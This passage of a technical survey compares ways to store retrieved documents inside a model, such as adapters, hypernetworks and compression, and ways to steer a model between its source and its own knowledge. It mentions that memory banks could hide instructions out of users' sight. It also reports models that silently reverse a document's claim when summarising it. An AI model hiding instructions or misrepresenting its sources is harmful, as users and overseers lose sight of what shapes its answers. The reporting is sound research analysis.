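Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, put each document into its own LoRA adapter before any question arrives. Training on the raw text is not enough, because a model can memorise a page word for word and still fail to answer questions about it. The system therefore creates extra training material:

1. **Rewrite.** The model rewrites the document in different words. The returns policy might become "Customers have 30 days to send an item back."
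2. **Ask and answer.** The model writes three questions about the document and answers them, for example "How long do I have to return a kettle?" and "30 days".
3. **Train.** The system joins the rewritten document to each question and answer, and trains a small adapter to predict every token of the result. The adapter changes only the MLP weights.

When a customer asks a question, an ordinary search picks the three most relevant documents. The system adds their adapters together and attaches the sum to the model:

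W′ = W + α Σⱼ AⱼBⱼᵀ

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two small matrices for document j, and α sets the strength. The model then receives only the question as input, and the system removes the adapters after the model answers.

Su and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, Llama-3-8B scored 22.8 out of 100 with pasted text, 35.6 with adapters and 45.6 with both. Adapters also beat pasted text on the other three benchmarks with this model, but Llama-3.2-1B did worse with adapters than with pasted text on two of the four. Leaving out both the rewriting and the questions lowered scores throughout, and the questions mattered more.

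The gains may also come partly from the model learning the expected form of an answer, which raises F1. Su and colleagues suggest this explanation for one of their experiments, in which they trained the adapter on 600 general question-and-answer pairs before training it on the document. Llama-3-8B's score on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 45.4 to 55.9, even though the general pairs contained no test questions.

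### Testing adapters on facts the model could not know

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that F1 had favoured adapters unfairly. In one example, the question is what a singer fractured in an accident. With an adapter, the model answers "her nose" and scores 1.0. With the article in the prompt, it gives the same answer, adds that she lost some teeth, and scores 0.33.

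They repeated the tests with a second model as judge, which checked only whether each reply contained the correct answer. It agreed with human markers on 96.7% of 300 replies. They also removed worked examples from the prompts and from the adapters' training, so that an adapter could not score higher by learning the answer format from them.

For a stricter test, they collected 300 news articles from 2025, all newer than the models' training data, and generated 600 questions about them. They gave each method the correct passages, so search errors could not affect the result. They did the same with two sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

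| Questions | No source | Adapter | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA, correct passages | 20.3 | 32.3 | 67.3 | 80.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, correct passages | 25.0 | 30.7 | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| Four benchmarks, passages found by search | 27.9 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 34.4 |

On recent news, the text raised the score by 54 points and the adapter raised it by 4.5, about 8% as much. A question about a shop's return period that changed last week is much like these news questions, so a model using an adapter made this way would usually get it wrong.

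The last row looks better for adapters, partly because pasting the retrieved passages into the prompt lowered the model's score on two of the four benchmarks. Adapters made from the same passages raised the score on those two. With two smaller models, pasted text beat adapters on this average too.

**Multi-hop questions.** An adapter alone was far worse than text at combining facts, but adding it to the text raised the 7B model's score by 13 points on HotpotQA and 7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. To check whether the gain came from the documents or from general practice at answering questions, Tang and colleagues trained one generic adapter on 400 mixed examples. With text plus the generic adapter, the 7B model scored 73.0 on HotpotQA and 54.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, below its scores with text plus the documents' own adapters. They conclude that most of the gain comes from the documents. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B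 scored higher on 2WikiMultihopQA with text plus the generic adapter (47.3) than with text plus the documents' own (40.0), so practice with the task explains part of the improvement, at least for small models.

To test the effect of noise, Tang and colleagues replaced one or all of the retrieved passages with random ones. Adapters never did worse than having no source, even when every passage was irrelevant, and text plus adapters beat text alone at every level of noise. They take this to mean that the model can recognise and ignore irrelevant adapters. A simpler explanation is that the adapters have so little effect even with relevant passages that irrelevant ones can't do much harm. Random passages are also easier noise to handle than the shop's old 14-day page would be, because that page is on the right subject.

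Adapters made from two passages of the same article were more alike on average than adapters from different articles, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The adapters also changed the model's predictions mainly in its last layers. Tang and colleagues infer that an adapter stores the general sense of a document and loses its details. That would explain why it helps the model use a text that is also in the prompt. However, the best-scoring setup needs both the adapter and the text, so it gives up the shorter prompt that was the main reason for injecting the document.

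### Generating an adapter in one pass

Training a separate adapter for every page is slow, so several groups use hypernetworks, which are networks that generate an adapter from a document. Tang and colleagues tested an early one, DyP-RAG, on their news questions with two small models. The models scored 9.2% and 6.0% with DyP-RAG, compared with 8.5% and 7.2% with no source, and neither difference was statistically significant. DyP-RAG generated nearly identical adapters for different documents, so it had apparently learned to produce one general adapter for answering questions.

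*Doc-to-LoRA* trains its hypernetwork differently. Take a document c, a question x and an answer y. The original model reads the document and the question, while a copy with the generated adapter reads only the question. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_adapted(y | x) )

where KL measures how far the copy's probabilities are from those of the model that read the document. Repeating this over many documents and questions teaches the hypernetwork to produce adapters for documents it has never seen.

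To make an adapter, the system runs the document through the frozen model and collects the activations at every layer. A fixed number of learned queries attend to these activations, and each query produces one row of A and the matching column of B. The adapter is therefore the same size for any document up to 8,000 tokens. The system cuts longer documents into chunks and joins the chunks' adapters, which has the same effect as adding their weight updates.

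The researchers tested this by hiding a sentence with a random four-digit number in a long document of filler text. Gemma-2-2B has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, but with a generated adapter it found the number almost every time in documents of up to 40,000 tokens. Guessing couldn't produce that result, so adapters can hold a new fact. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in the prompt. That is far better than the adapters did in the news test, but the models, questions and training all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

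According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), SHINE, another hypernetwork from 2026, adds learned "memory tokens" to the end of the document and generates the adapter from their states at every layer, which serve as a fixed-length summary. That paper introduces a third design, CLIK, which produces the weights for all layers together, whereas *Doc-to-LoRA* handles each layer separately.

Most of these tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but *Internalizer* generates adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens that the hypernetwork had not seen, the adapted model's first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. The test gives the model the correct text before each token it predicts, so the result shows that the adapter stores much of the document's content, but not that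 the model could answer questions about it. Even without the adapter, the model got most tokens right because ordinary prose is predictable. The number in "within 30 days" is much harder to predict, and *Internalizer* gives extra weight in training to hard tokens such as names and numbers.

### What happens when adapters are merged

A question may need two documents, such as the returns policy and the list of sale items. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system combines several generated adapters in *Latent Merger*. They merged the adapters for 2, 5 or 10 SQuAD passages into one and asked one question about each passage. The first row of the table shows the score when each question gets only its own passage's adapter. All scores are F1 out of 100.

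| Passages merged | Doc-to-LoRA, added | Doc-to-LoRA, learned merging | SHINE, added | SHINE, learned merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (no merging) | 66.8 | n/a | 56.8 | n/a |
| 2 | 30.9 | 50.7 | 12.2 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Adding two adapters cut the score by more than half, and adding ten left the model unable to answer, because a question about one document can also trigger another document's adapter. The simplest adapter adds a(b · x) to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input, b determines which inputs trigger the adapter, and a is what it adds. If the returns adapter has b = (1, 0) and the delivery adapter has b = (0, 1), a question about returns with x = (1, 0) triggers only the returns adapter. If the delivery adapter had b = (0.8, 0.6) instead, the same question would also trigger it at 80% strength, and the model would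 get a mixture of both documents.

Generated adapters overlap in this way. Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between SHINE's adapters for different passages and 0.14 between *Doc-to-LoRA*'s. Adapters they trained separately on each passage had similarities between 0.001 and 0.025. The shared part grows with every adapter added. Ten unrelated adapters of equal size add up to about 3.2 times the size of one, but ten as similar as SHINE's add up to about 9.5 times.

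Scaling the sum down prevented the collapse but did not restore the lost information. Dividing it by ten raised the ten-passage score for *Doc-to-LoRA* from 0.6 to 18.6. The learned method in the table combines the hypernetwork's internal vectors before the last step turns them into weights. It usually did better, but with ten passages it still lost almost half of SHINE's score and more than two thirds of the score for *Doc-to-LoRA*.

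The hidden-number test, where *Doc-to-LoRA* joined up to 40 chunks without trouble, was much easier. *Doc-to-LoRA* had to find one fact among filler, and its training had included documents cut into as many as eight chunks. *Internalizer* tries to avoid the overlap by generating the shared part once and attaching it separately, so that joining more chunks does not add more copies of it.

Yang and colleagues did not merge the adapters from Parametric RAG. Those adapters come from separate training runs, like the nearly unrelated ones in Yang and colleagues' comparison, so adding three of them may do less harm. The researchers also did not test contradictory documents, such as the 14-day and 30-day policies.

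### Compressing a document into a few vectors

The remaining method shortens the input and leaves the weights unchanged. A compressor turns a document of L tokens into L/r vectors, rounded up, where r is the compression ratio. At a ratio of 16, a 160-token returns page becomes ten vectors.

To shorten a document of L tokens by a factor of r, the usual compressor adds L/r special tokens after it, runs everything through a language model and keeps the final states of the special tokens. In *No Mean Feat*, Feldman and Artzi (2025) compared this with a simpler method that lets every token attend to the whole document, including the tokens after it, and then averages the final states in groups of r. They trained both compressors so that a model reading the vectors would give the same probabilities as one reading the full text. The model that reads the vectors also gets some training, so this approach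 does not work with an unmodified model.

The tests used six sets of reading questions. The passages averaged 375 tokens, and each contained the information required to answer. The table gives average F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, which scored 74.3 with the full text of the passage and 23.1 without it.

| Compressor | 4 times shorter | 16 times shorter | 128 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tokens | 67.0 | 56.2 | 47.5 |
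| Special tokens that can all attend to each other | 69.2 | 60.3 | 46.9 |
| Averaging | 71.7 | 63.9 | 47.9 |

With averaging, the model kept about 95% of the passage's benefit at a compression ratio of 4, 80% at 16 and 48% at 128, where the average passage had shrunk to only three vectors. Smaller models lost more. Qwen3-0.6B kept 68% of the benefit at a ratio of 16 and 37% at 128.

The losses were similar for documents of up to 8,000 tokens. On questions about a single long document, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.3 with the full text, 39.7 at a ratio of 4, 32.5 at 16 and 24.2 at 128. It scored 10.1 with no document.

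These averages don't show which details are lost first. If a compressor lost the exception for sale items, most questions about the returns page would still get the right answer, so a shop would have to test the exceptions separately before choosing a compression ratio.

Feldman and Artzi also tested LLMLingua-2, which shortens a text by deleting its less important words. At a compression ratio of 4, it scored 42.4, compared with 71.7 for averaging. LLMLingua-2 therefore looks like a weak baseline for *Doc-to-LoRA*, which performed about as well as LLMLingua-2 did when it kept 40% of the text.

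### Comparing the routes

The table compares the routes for one 375-token passage. "Benefit" is each route's improvement over having no source, as a share of the improvement from pasted text. The storage figures are approximate and come from models of different sizes.

| Form | Fidelity | Storage | To remove the document | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Complete | 1.5 KB | Delete the text | Everything |
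| Full cache | Same outputs as text in one test | 53 MiB | Delete the file | Only a separate copy of the text |
| Compressed tokens | 95% of the benefit at a ratio of 4, 80% at 16 | 0.7 MiB at a ratio of 4, 0.2 MiB at 16 | Delete the vectors | Only a separate copy of the text |
| Trained adapter | 8% of the benefit on recent news | 5 to 7 MB | Delete the adapter | Only a separate copy of the text |
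| Generated adapter | 82.5% of the score with text on SQuAD | A few MB, or only the text | Delete the text and any saved adapter | The text, if the system stores that instead |

**Fidelity.** The rows come from different questions and models, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested caches and adapters on the same questions and also found that caches did better. A cache is the safest internal method for a policy with numbers and exceptions.

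An adapter takes up less space than a full cache, and its size stays the same across short documents, but it takes more computation to prepare. Su and colleagues estimate that making one takes as much computation as generating text 12 times the document's length. Assuming six retrieved documents per question, they calculate that adapters save computation overall once a service answers more than twice as many questions as it has documents. By the same calculation, the three documents per question used in their experiments would require about four questions per document. They suggest making adapters only for popular pages.

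The time savings are also smaller than they first appear. Su and colleagues report that adapters cut the time per question on one benchmark from 3.03 to 2.34 seconds, a saving of 23%. Including the 0.32 seconds needed to merge and load the adapters reduces the saving to 12%. Tang and colleagues say that in a busy service, constantly swapping adapters makes this method slower than text retrieval. Among bank methods, *Memory Inception* generated text 11% faster than prompting on HARDMath, but its answers were longer, so the whole test took 16.4 hours instead of 13.3.

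Removing a whole document is simple as long as it has its own file. But after learned merging, an engineer can't subtract one document from the result and has to merge the others again. Another variant, PolyP-RAG, spreads a whole collection over a few shared adapters, so removing one page would probably mean retraining them. These conclusions are inferences from how the systems work, since the studies did not report deletion tests.

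Every internal method makes it harder to remove a single sentence. In a cache, each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so those of every token after the deleted sentence are still affected by it. With averaging, every vector can contain information from the whole page. If the shop drops its exception for sale items, it has to process the page again.

**Readability.** *vSFT* (2026) points out that a system with a hypernetwork can store and edit its adapters as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when it needs them. An engineer could then change "30 days" to "45 days" in a text file, and the hypernetwork would generate the next adapter from the new wording. The file would not show how much of the text the adapter had captured.

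Text kept out of the prompt is also invisible to users. *Memory Inception* warns that someone could use a bank to hide instructions that would be visible in a prompt. It recommends that operators disclose their banks, restrict who can change them and log their use.

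## Deciding between the retrieved source and what the model already knows

Even when a cache gives the model the whole returns policy, the model may still answer "14 days", because the old figure remains in its weights. Several groups have tried to resolve such conflicts with steering vectors. They use the vectors, which store facts badly, only to change how much the model relies on a source it can already read. This works in tests where the goal is to follow the source. Whether it makes answers more accurate depends on how often the source is right.

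### How researchers create a conflict

A conflict experiment requires questions the model can answer from training and sources that give different answers. NQ-Swap, which most of the studies below use, takes questions from an existing collection and replaces the answer in each accompanying passage with a false one. In one passage, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes. MacNoise alters retrieved passages in a similar way.

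To test which source a model relies on, researchers ask each question twice, once alone and once after a passage that gives a different answer. If the model's first answer is correct, the fact is part of its parametric knowledge, and the second reply shows whether it uses that knowledge or the passage. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, search the start of each reply for both answers. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B gave only the passage's answer to 49.4% of the questions and only its own to 33.7%. The remaining replies contained both answers or neither.

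Results depend heavily on which questions the researchers keep. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used only questions on which the model had ignored the passage. The models therefore scored between 0% and 3% before steering, and almost any change counted as progress. Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly.

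When the passage is false, an answer of "775" must have come from the source, so the test clearly shows that the model used it. But the model then succeeds by repeating a falsehood, whereas the shop wants it to follow a source that is true.

### A single direction towards the source

Lou and colleagues compute their vector as the usual difference of means. They take the average state for many questions alone and subtract the average for the same questions after a conflicting passage. Because they subtract in this order, a negative strength α pushes the model towards the source and a positive α pushes it towards its parametric knowledge. Suppose the state had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0) without a passage and (0.6, 0.8) with one. The vector would be (0.4, −0.8). Adding it at α = −0.5 to a state of (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.4, 1.2), which is further from the no-passage average.

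The system adds the vector at a single layer, and only at the last token of the prompt. Lou and colleagues choose the layer where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity, which was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B. They exclude the final layer, where the averages may differ only because the model has already selected different words.

They then tested whether a direction computed from simple factual conflicts would work on other tasks. For each of four models, they computed the direction on NQ-Swap and applied it to the other tasks without adjusting it. Each table cell gives the percentage score before and after steering.

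| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, towards the source | 49.4 → 55.5 | 36.7 → 56.0 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 45.8 → 60.2 |
| NQ-Swap, towards parametric knowledge | 33.7 → 56.8 | 46.5 → 54.6 | 32.8 → 80.9 | 42.2 → 59.0 |
| RGB (false passages) | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG (retrieved web pages) | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
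| LoCoMo-Plus (earlier conversation) | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval (long chat histories) | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval (rules for the reply) | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |

Every score rose, which is good evidence that the direction has some general effect. Vectors made from random splits of the data changed little.

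However, RGB's passages are deliberately false, and a model scores a point for adopting the false answer, so the large gains on RGB are not gains in accuracy. The successes that Lou and colleagues list include changing the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump and the release of GPT-3 from 2020 to 2010. CRAG is closer to what a shop's assistant does. It uses real search results, some of them stale or only partly relevant, and scores correct answers. The gain on CRAG was between 1.1 and 2.5 points.

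The effect also varied across factual conflicts. On ParaConflict, a set of synthetic passages, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards its own knowledge raised the share of parametric answers from 15.8% to 83.9%. On CounterFact, another set of altered facts, the share rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%. When the evidence in the prompt was already strong, steering added little. At the strongest of four levels, Llama followed the source in 73.5% of cases without steering and 74.8% with it.

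For some questions, steering failed at every strength that Lou and colleagues tried. One passage placed the George V Coast in Africa (it is in Antarctica), and the model kept answering "Africa" however strongly they steered it towards its parametric knowledge. When they steered it towards a passage that said the Titanic sank in Saint Petersburg, it kept giving a blended answer, "Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean". When asked which college the characters of *Gossip Girl* attend, the model switched from a wrong answer to the name of a secondary school in the series, which was neither the correct answer nor the passage's.

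The direction may not represent conflict. One set of prompts has a passage and the other has none, so the direction must also encode the presence of a passage. Lou and colleagues checked this by building directions from passages that agreed with the model and from irrelevant passages. These had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.88, respectively, with the original direction. They steered less well, but still raised parametric answers on ParaConflict from 15.9% to more than 70%, compared with 86.5% for the original. If the direction mostly encodes "use the passage", it isn't clear how it could distinguish a good passage from a bad one.

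An engineer copying the method should also check the sign of α, because the appendix's examples from the complex tasks use positive values to push the model towards the prompt, while the method section uses negative values for this.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A difference of means combines everything that differs between two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split a model's state into separate parts, so that an engineer can change one of them and leave the rest alone. It is a small network that rewrites the state h as a sum of directions:

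h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each pair of an activation zᵢ and a direction dᵢ is a feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of h and penalises each nonzero activation. The SAE has far more features than h has numbers (about 131,000 per layer in the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues used), but only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as a topic or a habit of phrasing. To steer with feature i, the system adds αdᵢ to the residual stream.

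The right features are hard to find. SPARE, an earlier method, ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much information a feature's activation carries about whether the model followed the source. It then steers the model with many of the highest-ranked features, often across several layers. Zhang and colleagues call this mass steering.

Most features had little effect when tested one at a time in Gemma-2-9B, and a few worked better alone than the whole batch did. In one layer, the strongest feature ranked fairly low by mutual information. Mutual information only measures correlation, so a feature can rank high because something else activates both it and a useful feature. Adding many such features dilutes the effect of the useful ones.

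Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), looks for features that other features act through:

1. **Push one feature at a time.** In each layer, the system takes the ten features with the highest mutual information among those that are more active when the model follows the source. It strengthens each one separately on ten sample questions and records which features rise most in that layer and the later ones.
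2. **Count the arrows.** If strengthening feature A raises feature B, the system draws an arrow from A to B. Features with the most incoming arrows become candidates.
3. **Choose a layer.** The system tests the candidates alone on 200 questions and finds the layer with the most effective one. It then steers with the candidates in that layer and the layers before it.

For Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise, eight features remained, in layers 24 to 28. Drawing the arrows for that model took about four hours on one GPU.

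The table compares KPI with SPARE and with a prompt containing three examples of following the source. The last two columns show scores on questions where the source and the model already agreed. The unsteered models scored at least 99% on these questions.

| Conflict set and model | Examples in prompt | SPARE | KPI | SPARE, no conflict | KPI, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | 22.8 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
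| NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | 13.7 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama-3-8B | 9.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| MacNoise, Gemma-2-9B | 7.5 | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18% over the best mass-steering method. The mean score rose by about ten points, from 56.7 to 66.8. Much of the rise comes from Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise, where SPARE steered at layers on either side of layer 28, the layer that KPI identified as most important. Without that result, the average gain is 5.6 points, or about 9%.

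The reduction in side effects is more consistent. KPI's scores on the no-conflict questions fell less than SPARE's in every row, although the difference was tiny in the last one. On grade-school mathematics problems, KPI lowered scores by one to five points. When Zhang and colleagues added the vectors at every token instead of only the last prompt token, SPARE's scores on a broad knowledge test fell to roughly the level of guessing, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. KPI's scores stayed at 60% or higher, compared with 64% to 70% without steering.

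KPI also needs suitable SAEs for several consecutive layers, and Zhang and colleagues found none for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

In their measurements, strengthening a key feature made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer inside the passage. The vector helps attention retrieve an answer that is already there rather than supplying one itself, which may help explain why this kind of steering works when storing facts as vectors does not.

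All of these experiments put the passage in the prompt as readable text, so applying their results to internal injection requires inference. A direction learned from pasted passages could plausibly also work with a cached document, because attention can read the document's keys and values. The same direction might do nothing with an adapter, which has no position for attention to read. None of these studies tested either case.

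### When more trust lowers accuracy

Zhang and colleagues state that they assume the retrieved evidence should be followed. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Consider only conflicts in which exactly one side is right. Let f be the share in which the model follows the source, and p the share in which the source is wrong. The model answers correctly when it follows a right source or rejects a wrong one:

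accuracy = f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p

A steering result in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides plausible values of f. When Gemma-3-27B was asked to summarise documents whose main claim contradicted what models learn in training, steering raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%.

| Share of wrong sources, p | Accuracy at f = 0.76 | Accuracy at f = 0.93 |
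|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

These accuracies are only illustrative, because Zahraei and colleagues scored summaries rather than answers to questions, and their documents were not a sample of real sources. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. More trust helps when p is below one half and hurts when it is above.

Even when a shop's documents are well kept, p can be large, because it counts only the conflicts, and the source is wrong in a larger share of them when the model is usually right. Suppose that 95% of the sources are right, that the model without them is right on 80% of questions, and that the two err independently. Out of 1,000 questions, only the source is right on 190 and only the model is right on 40, so p is 40/230, or 0.17. With the same sources and a model that is right on 98% of questions, the counts are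 19 and 49, and p rises to 49/68, or 0.72.

The shop should steer the model towards the source where the model's own knowledge is poor, such as on the shop's return period. But the model may well be more reliable than an old product page about whether a kettle is safe to use with hard water.

The formula also assumes that the model follows right and wrong sources equally often. If the rates differ, it becomes:

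accuracy = f_right(1 − p) + (1 − f_wrong)p

If a model already follows nearly all right sources, steering it toward sources in general can do little except raise f_wrong. A method that made the model follow right sources more often without raising f_wrong would help at any p, but the evidence on irrelevant and outdated passages suggests that current steering doesn't do this.

### Irrelevant passages and excessive strength

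In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested what else changes when steering makes a model follow its source. They compared five ways of computing the steering vector or direction on four models, with three versions of each question. One question was who won the 1994 US college basketball championship. The first version adds a passage naming the wrong winner, the second has no passage, and the third adds a true but useless sentence about the 1996 championship.

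The table gives the results for difference-of-means steering. The first column of results shows the share of replies that matched the false passage, and the other two show the share that gave the true answer.

| Model | False passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
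| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

The other methods had the same problem. Across all five, the models followed the false passage more often, by 0.08 to 0.27, and gave the true answer less often after an irrelevant passage, by 0.10 to 0.25. Their accuracy without a passage mostly stayed the same, so the usual check, confirming that the steered model can still answer ordinary questions, would not have detected the damage.

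The problem goes beyond failing to spot false sources, because an irrelevant passage may not contradict anything. In the shop's case, the search might return a page promising delivery "within 5 days", and a steered model could give that as the return period. Search systems often return such passages. Goyal and Daumé included questions without a passage when computing their vectors, to protect the model's own knowledge, but irrelevant passages still distracted the model.

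Lou and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on questions without a conflict. On questions that the unsteered models answered perfectly, steering towards the source cut accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. Goyal and Daumé chose their steering strengths partly to preserve such answers, which may explain the difference. Either way, a system should not apply this kind of vector to every question. It could use a gate that applies the vector only when there is a relevant source, although a relevant source can still be wrong.

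Steering strength has to stay within a narrow range. Zahraei and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with the strength of their vector up to a maximum, then collapsed at about twice the best value. Performance fell more abruptly in Lou and colleagues' tests on MacNoise. Llama-3.1-8B gave 1,047 valid replies without steering and 706 at the chosen strength of −1.4. At −1.6, only 147 were valid, and the share of those that followed the source halved. In the tests on emails and summaries, the best strength for writing styles varied between tasks, so a setting tuned on short factual questions may be wrong for long customer conversations.

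### Outdated documents

A source can be wrong simply because it is old, without any attack or edits by a researcher. The misleading documents in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) are all based on official sources that were once correct. Although "poisoning" usually implies malice, nobody planted these documents to mislead the model.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules changed, from medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. For each case, they wrote a question with one current and one superseded answer. They counted an error only if the model answered correctly without a document but wrongly after reading an outdated one.

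Without an instruction to trust the document, outdated evidence overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they had little trouble using retrieved text. f_right was therefore already close to one, and the instruction mostly raised f_wrong. A steering vector that increases trust might do the same, but Ahmed and colleagues tested instructions, not vectors.

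Larger models were no better at resisting outdated documents. Across four open models and four domains, models abandoned between 17% and 91% of their correct answers when prompted to follow such documents. They did so least often on software questions and most often on medical ones. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly on its own.

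The shop's index could easily contain a document like this. Suppose it still holds the old 14-day page, but the assistant runs on a newer model whose training data included the current 30-day policy. A vector that pushes the model towards the source would then make it more likely to give the wrong answer.

Adding only a date to the document had a small effect on the models' answers when Ahmed and colleagues tested it. They took 50 cases in which the old rule had a known end date and presented the same old document twice, dated once before the rule ended and once after, with nothing else in the prompt changed. When the prompt also stated when the rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters improved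 less.

The two large models evidently could compare dates, but they didn't do so reliably when they had to work out for themselves that a rule had expired. Ahmed and colleagues copied activations between paired prompts, in up to 20 cases per model, to find where this comparison affected the answer. When they copied the activations at the current date from a prompt where the document was still valid into one where it had expired, Qwen's preference shifted towards the old answer by 23.1 logits (raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities) and Llama's by 7.8. Copying the activations at the document's own date moved the preference by less than 0.1. Much of the early effect came from attention heads that also helped with other comparisons, such as checking whether a number exceeds a threshold.

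This is a more promising way to resolve conflicts than steering the model towards the source in every case, because the effect depends on whether the document still applies. Nobody has yet turned it into a steering method for a shop's documents, and in the experiment the dates had to be in the prompt.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep old documents from reaching the model. Their re-ranker orders search results by relevance, date and signs that a newer document has replaced them. When the dates were accurate, it reduced errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, which is useful but small compared with error rates of 30% or more. The benefit depends on reliable dates, and a page may carry the date of its last redesign instead of the date its policy took effect.

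A system that uses internal injection should store an end date with every cache, vector or adapter. The gate could then refuse an expired item before it reaches the model, so the model would not need to infer anything about dates. The studies did not test this arrangement, and someone at the shop would have to enter the date when the policy changes.

### Flagging the conflict or declining to answer

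Another policy is to leave the conflict unresolved. The assistant could tell the customer, "The current policy page lists 30 days, but I also have an older figure of 14", or pass the question to a member of staff. Either way, the system first has to detect the conflict.

The most direct check is to ask the question with and without the source and compare the answers, as researchers do when building their datasets. With internal injection, the run without the source would leave the gate closed. This doubles the work for each question, but an operator could do much of it in advance by testing each new document on a few likely questions when it enters the store. These tests would catch only the conflicts that those questions bring out.

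Activations may offer a way to detect, with less computation, when a document contradicts what the model has learned. Zahraei and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B on 82 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what the model had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. A simple classifier using only the model's activations at layer 30 distinguished the versions with 98.2% accuracy on pairs held out of its training.

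That figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary conflicts. Of the 82 claims, 55 concerned social bias and the rest health or science, so the classifier may partly have detected offensive or dangerous statements. The documents also followed fixed templates. We don't know whether the classifier would detect a disagreement between 14 and 30 days. It also detects only that a source disagrees with the model, so it can't distinguish a correct new policy from a false one.

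The case for telling the user about conflicts is stronger because models already fail to disclose some of them. Zahraei and colleagues found that models asked to summarise a document sometimes reversed its claim without comment. In one example, the document stated that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was instructed to report what the document said, but wrote that the experts had refuted this claim. The correction is accurate about radiation, but it isn't in the document, so a summary that linked to the document would misrepresent its source.

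A better response, which the scoring also accepts, is to report the claim and add a separate note of disagreement. Gemma-3-27B did this for 24.4% of the documents on sensitive subjects. When the prompt told Gemma-3-12B to be faithful to the source and add no knowledge or opinion of its own, the share of acceptable summaries on social topics fell from 86.9% to 60.6%, largely because the instruction also ruled out honest disclaimers. Steering the model strongly towards the source might have a similar effect, since it also discourages the model from mentioning its own answer.

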